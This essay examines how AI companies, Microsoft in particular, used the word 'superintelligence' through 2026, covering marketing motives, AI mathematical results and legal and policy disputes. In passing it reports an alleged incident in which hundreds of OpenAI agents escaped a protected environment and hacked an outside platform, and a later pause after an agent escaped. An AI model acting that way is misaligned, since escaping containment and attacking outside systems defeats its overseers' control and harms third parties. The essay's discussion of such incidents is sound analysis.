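On 2 June 2026, in *Building a hill-climbing machine* (2026), Suleyman announced seven models that Microsoft had developed itself, along with plans for a "superintelligence lab". The main one was MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) calls it a step towards humanist superintelligence and says it performs well in software engineering and mathematics. Microsoft opened it to the public for testing in August, and the updated announcement, Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026), offered it for a "wide-range of intensive enterprise tasks". Suleyman had promised systems that would tend towards a single domain, but MAI-Thinking-1 is a general model by any ordinary standard.

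MAI-Code-1-Flash is more specialised. Microsoft built it for two programming tools, GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code. Willison (2026) reports that it has 137 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and uses 5 billion of them at a time. MAI-Thinking-1 has a trillion and uses 35 billion. A small model for one kind of work fits the 2025 plan fairly well, but programming is an awkward choice for a company worried about AI improving itself, because AI systems are software.

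The other models that Microsoft AI was featuring in September transcribe speech, generate images and produce spoken audio. These narrow systems raise few of the control problems in Suleyman's essay. But none of the featured models was designed for medicine, energy or materials, the fields he had used to explain why the world needed humanist superintelligence. Microsoft instead described its general model as a step towards that goal.

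This doesn't show that Microsoft abandoned the plan, because a company may need a strong general model before it can build good specialist products, as the results with o3 suggested. But in that case Microsoft can't keep its most capable models safe by making them narrow, and their safety depends much more on the code of conduct.

### Staying behind the frontier

Suleyman, still chief executive of Microsoft AI in December 2026, told the Fortune conference that the company was "probably like two months behind, maybe three months behind the absolute frontier". He said this was deliberate, "because I think the cost of being at the absolute frontier is very high". Staying behind to save money does not necessarily make anything safer, but listeners could take the delay as the sacrifice of capability he had promised a year earlier, because he had just called safety, alignment and containment the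 only thing that mattered.

There is good reason to doubt that the gap was mainly a choice about safety. Suleyman was already planning to trail OpenAI in early 2025, when Microsoft's contract limited what it could build. He expected his new team to need a year or two to build frontier models even without those limits, so Microsoft was likely to be behind in 2026 whether or not it wanted to be.

The gap may also have been larger than he said. Thurrott's *Build 2026* (2026) reported in June that MAI-Thinking-1 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on a test of programming ability. That put it about four months behind on that test, and only selected customers could use it at the time. Microsoft was still featuring the same reasoning model in September. One benchmark is a rough guide, though, and MAI-Thinking-1 is a medium-sized model that Microsoft designed to be cheap to run. Suleyman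 may also have had an unreleased model in mind. But other labs have unreleased models too, which a comparison with public models would leave out. According to Mills, some employees think some of those models are too powerful ever to release.

Better evidence of a deliberate delay would be a finished frontier model that Microsoft had held back, or a rule written in advance about which capabilities it would postpone and what would have to happen before it pursued them. Evidence that the team had left available computing power unused would also help. Microsoft's public plans are evidence against a deliberate delay. In June Suleyman expected the computing power used to train frontier models to grow another thousandfold in three years, and he presented Microsoft's lab as part of that expansion.

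Even a deliberate delay would differ from the trade-off Suleyman described in 2025. Giving up autonomy or breadth would leave Microsoft with a permanently more limited system, while staying three months behind would only delay the same capabilities. The delay could still be useful if Microsoft spent it learning from other companies' accidents. Suleyman predicted that future systems would be "incredible planners, decision makers with great judgment and taste", which doesn't sound like a description of systems limited in autonomy or breadth.

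### The forecasts about work

The 2025 essay said that humanist AI would "support and grow human roles". In February 2026, Suleyman told the Financial Times that AI would completely take over most computer-based tasks in the next 12 to 18 months. He named accounting, legal work, marketing and project management. Microsoft later launched MAI-Thinking-1 with a promise to serve people and "not to replace them".

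In December he made a more cautious forecast, telling the Fortune audience that models would exceed human performance on "many, if not most" digital knowledge-work tasks, probably in 2027 and certainly by 2028. Lichtenberg called this "slightly roomier". The claim had changed as well as the date, since a model can do a task better than a person long before employers hand the task over. Employers may need to check its work, change their systems or keep someone legally responsible.

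Suleyman's prediction of widespread automation is consistent with his hope that people move on to better work. Automating most of the tasks in a job can also make the remaining tasks more valuable. But he predicted this level of automation for several professions at once, within a few years. It's hard to see how most people in them would keep their roles, let alone see them grow, without a deliberate effort by employers or governments.

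The rules on human control would do little to help, because a perfectly obedient system could replace an accountant on her employer's instructions. The employer would be the operator, whose policies rank second only to the code. The accountant might be neither an operator nor a user, in which case she would have no place in the chain of command.

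## Whether the word became marketing

People who call "superintelligence" marketing may mean that firms applied the word to lesser systems, that they chose it for commercial reasons, or that no existing system deserved it. Each of these can be true without the others. A firm could choose the word to impress investors and still use it in Bostrom's sense, and a firm that hasn't built superintelligence can honestly say that it hopes to.

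### Lesser systems under the same name

The table compares the main uses of the word by how far the system should surpass people, over what range of tasks, and with how much autonomy.

| Use | Level | Range | Autonomy | What it keeps of the older sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and Bostrom | Far above the best people | Virtually all domains | Not part of the definition | (the older sense itself) |
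| OpenAI in 2023 | Much higher than AGI | General | Not specified | Level and range |
| Meta's personal superintelligence | Not specified | Whatever the user wants | The user sets the goals | Range |
| Microsoft's medical superintelligence | Far above doctors | Diagnosis | Asks questions and orders tests, then stops | Level |
| Microsoft's humanist superintelligence | "Incredibly advanced", with no threshold | Tends towards one domain | Limited | Neither |

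Only OpenAI's 2023 usage keeps both parts of the older meaning, the level of ability and the range of tasks. Humanist superintelligence is the furthest from that meaning, because Suleyman favoured narrower systems and set no level of ability they had to reach. His limit on autonomy does not move the term further from the older meaning.

A narrower use need not mislead anyone. A reader can see that "medical superintelligence" covers only medicine, and researchers can test the claim by comparing the system with doctors. "Humanist" and "personal" are less informative, because they describe whom the system serves without indicating that its maker has dropped a requirement. Fortune (2025) reported in August that some people in the industry saw a shift from a "monolithic AGI fantasy" to domain-specific "superintelligences", a plural that would have made little sense under Bostrom's definition.

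### Why firms chose the word

Goldman and Kahn wrote on the day of Suleyman's announcement that superintelligence was, for now, "better marketing than science". They argued that no such system existed and that scientists disagreed about whether current methods could produce one. These are good reasons to doubt that Microsoft would succeed, but they don't explain why it chose the word.

The Verge's *It's the great AGI rebrand*, from December 2025, came closer to an explanation. The article, whose full text also appeared as Digitpatrox's *Even the AI companies are tired of talking about AGI*, argues that firms were replacing "AGI" with new phrases that meant much the same thing. It calls humanist superintelligence "Zuckerberg's manifesto in a different font" and describes the website Microsoft launched with it, which had soft colours, pictures of nature and the heading "Approachable Intelligence".

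The comparison is fair about the tone and some of the promises, since both firms offered everyone an assistant for learning and personal goals. But it leaves out the main difference, which is that Suleyman wanted to limit what a system could do and how independently it could act, while Zuckerberg wanted users to decide what it was for.

One likely motive was recruitment. *Narrative power in the AI era*, by the venture capital firm Foundation Capital, argues that a superintelligence lab is a "far more compelling rallying cry" for top researchers than work on advertising. This is plausible for Meta, which makes its money from advertising and was hiring from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The case is weaker for Microsoft, whose team already included researchers hired from those companies and from Meta when Suleyman announced it, according to Goldman and Kahn. The announcement can't have attracted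 those researchers, though it may have helped with later hiring.

Foundation Capital also thinks the label helped Meta justify its enormous spending on AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes a related argument about AGI. It says the technology's promised effects on society are central to the firms' "sales pitch for investment", and cites a March 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Sutskever's start-up, Safe Superintelligence, was worth $30 billion. The company was then less than a year old and had released no product. Investors were willing to pay for the prospect of superintelligence, though they were also paying for Sutskever's record.

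But Shay Boloor, a market strategist at Futurum Equities, told Fortune that markets reward execution, not vague "someday superintelligence" narratives. If he was right, a large public company such as Microsoft had less to gain from the word than a start-up without a product.

Firms also had reasons to stop talking about AGI. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said definitions of it differed so much that the difficulty of building it varied "by factors of a trillion". Altman called it "not a super useful term", and Amodei said he had always thought of it as a marketing term. The Verge's article adds that AGI had become frightening after years of the companies' own warnings, so less loaded terms were easier to sell.

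That last explanation fits "useful general intelligence", Amazon's phrase, better than it fits "superintelligence", which is at least as frightening. Albergotti pointed out that the word was sure to concern people who worked on AI safety, since hundreds of prominent people had called for a ban on superintelligence only the month before. If Microsoft and Meta wanted to reassure the public, they did it by adding "humanist" and "personal" to a noun that still suggested enormous power. When Zuckerberg used "personal" in an interview, Siegler, a technology writer, first took it as a description of Meta's approach but concluded that Zuckerberg was "trying to brand it".

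Their contracts gave Microsoft and OpenAI another reason to avoid saying "AGI". The 2019 agreement let Microsoft use OpenAI's technology until OpenAI achieved AGI, a term the agreement apparently did not fully define. This clause explains OpenAI's caution better than Microsoft's choice of words, because Microsoft could not end its own rights by announcing that it was pursuing AGI. Only a declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI could do that, and under the October 2025 terms an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration.

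Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* argued more harshly that firms were dropping AGI because language models could not achieve it. On this view, "superintelligence" is an odd replacement because it is a harder goal. The new word would help a firm escape an awkward promise only if people expected superintelligence later than AGI or never checked whether it had arrived, and neither Meta nor Microsoft gave them a way to check.

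Microsoft's ordinary customers probably had little to do with its choice of the word, since Albergotti thought they cared more about reliability. Businesses had adopted AI more slowly because it behaved unpredictably and people still had to supervise it in important work. Microsoft wanted AI in Office and Windows that could automate complex tasks with little customisation, so it had a commercial reason to promise control, which is the "humanist" part of the phrase. Albergotti still considered Suleyman's safety concerns genuine, because Suleyman had raised them long before ChatGPT.

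The evidence therefore shows that the word was useful, especially to Meta and to start-ups, but that is only circumstantial evidence of motive, because people can sincerely believe something that helps their business. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI risk at Cambridge, suggested in a March report by Fortune (2025) that researchers who are very optimistic about present methods are more likely to join the companies developing them. That would make the industry more confident than academia even if nobody exaggerated.

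### Whether any system deserved it

Goldman and Kahn were right in November 2025 that no superintelligent system existed. Much of the criticism dates from that year, so the critics could not consider the results AI has since produced in mathematics and computer science.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis held that any method of solving 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of simple logical conditions can all be met at once, needs time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reported that the proof came with a version that a computer had checked line by line. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

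In November, AI settled what Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, 2026). One result was a method for linear programming, which finds the best solution under a set of linear constraints. The number of arithmetic steps the method takes does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. The other result disproved a conjecture about how many edges one must follow to get from one corner of a high-dimensional shape to another. AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, that month.

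Two more results followed in early December. An Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, by constructing a counterexample, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. An OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, as GeekRadar (2026) explains in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

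Within mathematics, these results largely answer the question of level. The best specialists had failed for decades to solve some of these problems, and AI solved all of them in about six weeks. Genewein and colleagues required a superintelligence to outperform large groups of experts, and the mathematicians who had worked on these problems were such a group, though not a coordinated one. But the results are a selection of successes, because companies rarely publish lists of the problems their models failed to solve. P versus NP, the best-known question in theoretical computer science, was still open on 3 December, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture* (2026).

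They provide much less evidence of range. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof, which gives a clear signal of success during training and afterwards. No comparable check exists for running a school or negotiating a ceasefire, and Bostrom's definition includes general wisdom and social skills. But Claude is a general-purpose model, so its achievements can't be dismissed as narrow the way AlphaFold's can.

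The evidence on autonomy is mixed. A Claude model found the central idea of Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm without human input, which shows that it could do original research alone. That is different from choosing its own goals or acting freely in the world. Some systems have acted more freely than their makers intended. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that in July hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a protected environment and hacked an outside platform, and that OpenAI discovered this only days later. Such incidents show that people can lose control of a system well before it is better than them at everything.

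"Mathematical superintelligence" now reasonably describes existing systems. Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would need similar results across most other fields. Gizmodo's claim that language models could not even reach AGI now looks much weaker, partly because it relied on research that called their step-by-step reasoning "a mirage".

### People who took the word literally

One reply to the charge that the word became marketing is that many people, including some people building AI, used it in its older sense and acted on it. On 22 October 2025, two weeks before Suleyman's announcement, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agreed that companies would do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it.

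The early signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, five Nobel laureates, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed. The statement later had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a separate petition.

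*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, also reports a poll in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% did not want a race to build it. He seems to have inferred this from the 5% who supported the current lack of regulation, but people can oppose that without opposing a race.

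The signatories did not all mean the same thing by "superintelligence" either. Russell was worried about human extinction. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt thought that companies talking about superintelligence really meant AI that would imitate people, "groom our kids" and make money from advertisements. He objected to commercial products that might be nowhere near superintelligent.

The institute recommended that companies build controllable tools for particular problems in health, energy and education instead of superintelligence. Two weeks later, Suleyman proposed something very close to this and called it "superintelligence".

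Katja Grace, lead researcher at AI Impacts, which surveys people in the field, had thought superintelligence was something "you definitely shouldn't mention" if you wanted the public to take you seriously. In leaf.dance's *Are you feeling it?*, she observes that chief executives now mention it freely and are apparently planning to build it. She worries that their casual manner makes the plan feel acceptable. If the companies do intend to build superintelligence, treating the word as mere marketing could lead people to ignore that plan.

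James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, calls superintelligence "a quasi-political forecast" in an essay quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* He notes that the people warning most loudly about superintelligence are also building it. He argues that once people accept the technology as inevitable, they stop asking whether anyone should build it. The call for a prohibition shows that talk of superintelligence can also lead people to ask that question.

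OpenAI's leaders were still using the older sense a year later. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), labs would agree on a series of capability thresholds and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

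They also wrote that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped. If the pause set OpenAI back as much as they said, it is better evidence of sincerity than any definition. But the proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or provide a penalty. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

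Critics have also started to use executives' words against them in court. On 12 November 2026, four non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The complaint quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and Zuckerberg's concern that humanity should keep control of superintelligence "so it serves rather than endangers us". It also quotes a 2015 remark by Altman that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but "there will be great companies" in the meantime.

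The Altman quotation is weak evidence because it is old and sounds at least partly like a joke. Zuckerberg's is more useful to the plaintiffs because he was discussing the technology Meta says it is building. The companies could answer that their leaders were speculating, but playing down such statements would support the charge of marketing. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) described the case the day after the filing, when no court had ruled on the claims.

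### What a vague word costs in law

According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint lists "developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence" among five allegedly unlawful practices. A judge who agreed would have to decide what any order against the practice covered. It might cover an assistant that plans baking recipes if "superintelligence" is used in Meta's sense, but it might cover no existing product if the word is used in Bostrom's.

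The US government had already adopted the broadest meaning. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes Politico, which described the change as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order defines SI as whatever federal law already calls AI. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, so a program that recommends films would qualify. The order exempted existing rules, contracts and grants, and gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

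Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on government websites in December. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said Congress would use "SI" only for a large language model that had reached or come close to "the high bar of super intelligence". The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence, which would cover nearly all AI under the order's definition but only the most advanced models under Lieu's.

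Even careful advocates of a ban have used different definitions. The Future of Life Institute's statement refers to AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while its press release uses "most". A system could meet the press release's definition years before it met the statement's. If a law used "essentially all", a company could keep developing a system that was superhuman at science, programming and persuasion by pointing to a few ordinary tasks it did badly.

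OpenAI's proposed agreement has a similar difficulty. Its suggested measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Labs can compare models by a single score, but it does not directly measure how far a model exceeds people, and it leaves open whether the comparison should be with an average person, a leading expert or a large organisation. It also does not measure how much a model can do without permission. Altman and Brockman partly address this by tying the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do.

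Vague terms are most useful to firms that want to tell investors they are close to superintelligence while telling regulators otherwise. A law or agreement could prevent this by setting separate tests for level of ability, range of tasks and autonomy, and appointing an independent party to apply them. Microsoft and OpenAI took a partial step in 2025 when they assigned an expert panel to verify AGI, but a panel also needs a definition precise enough to apply.
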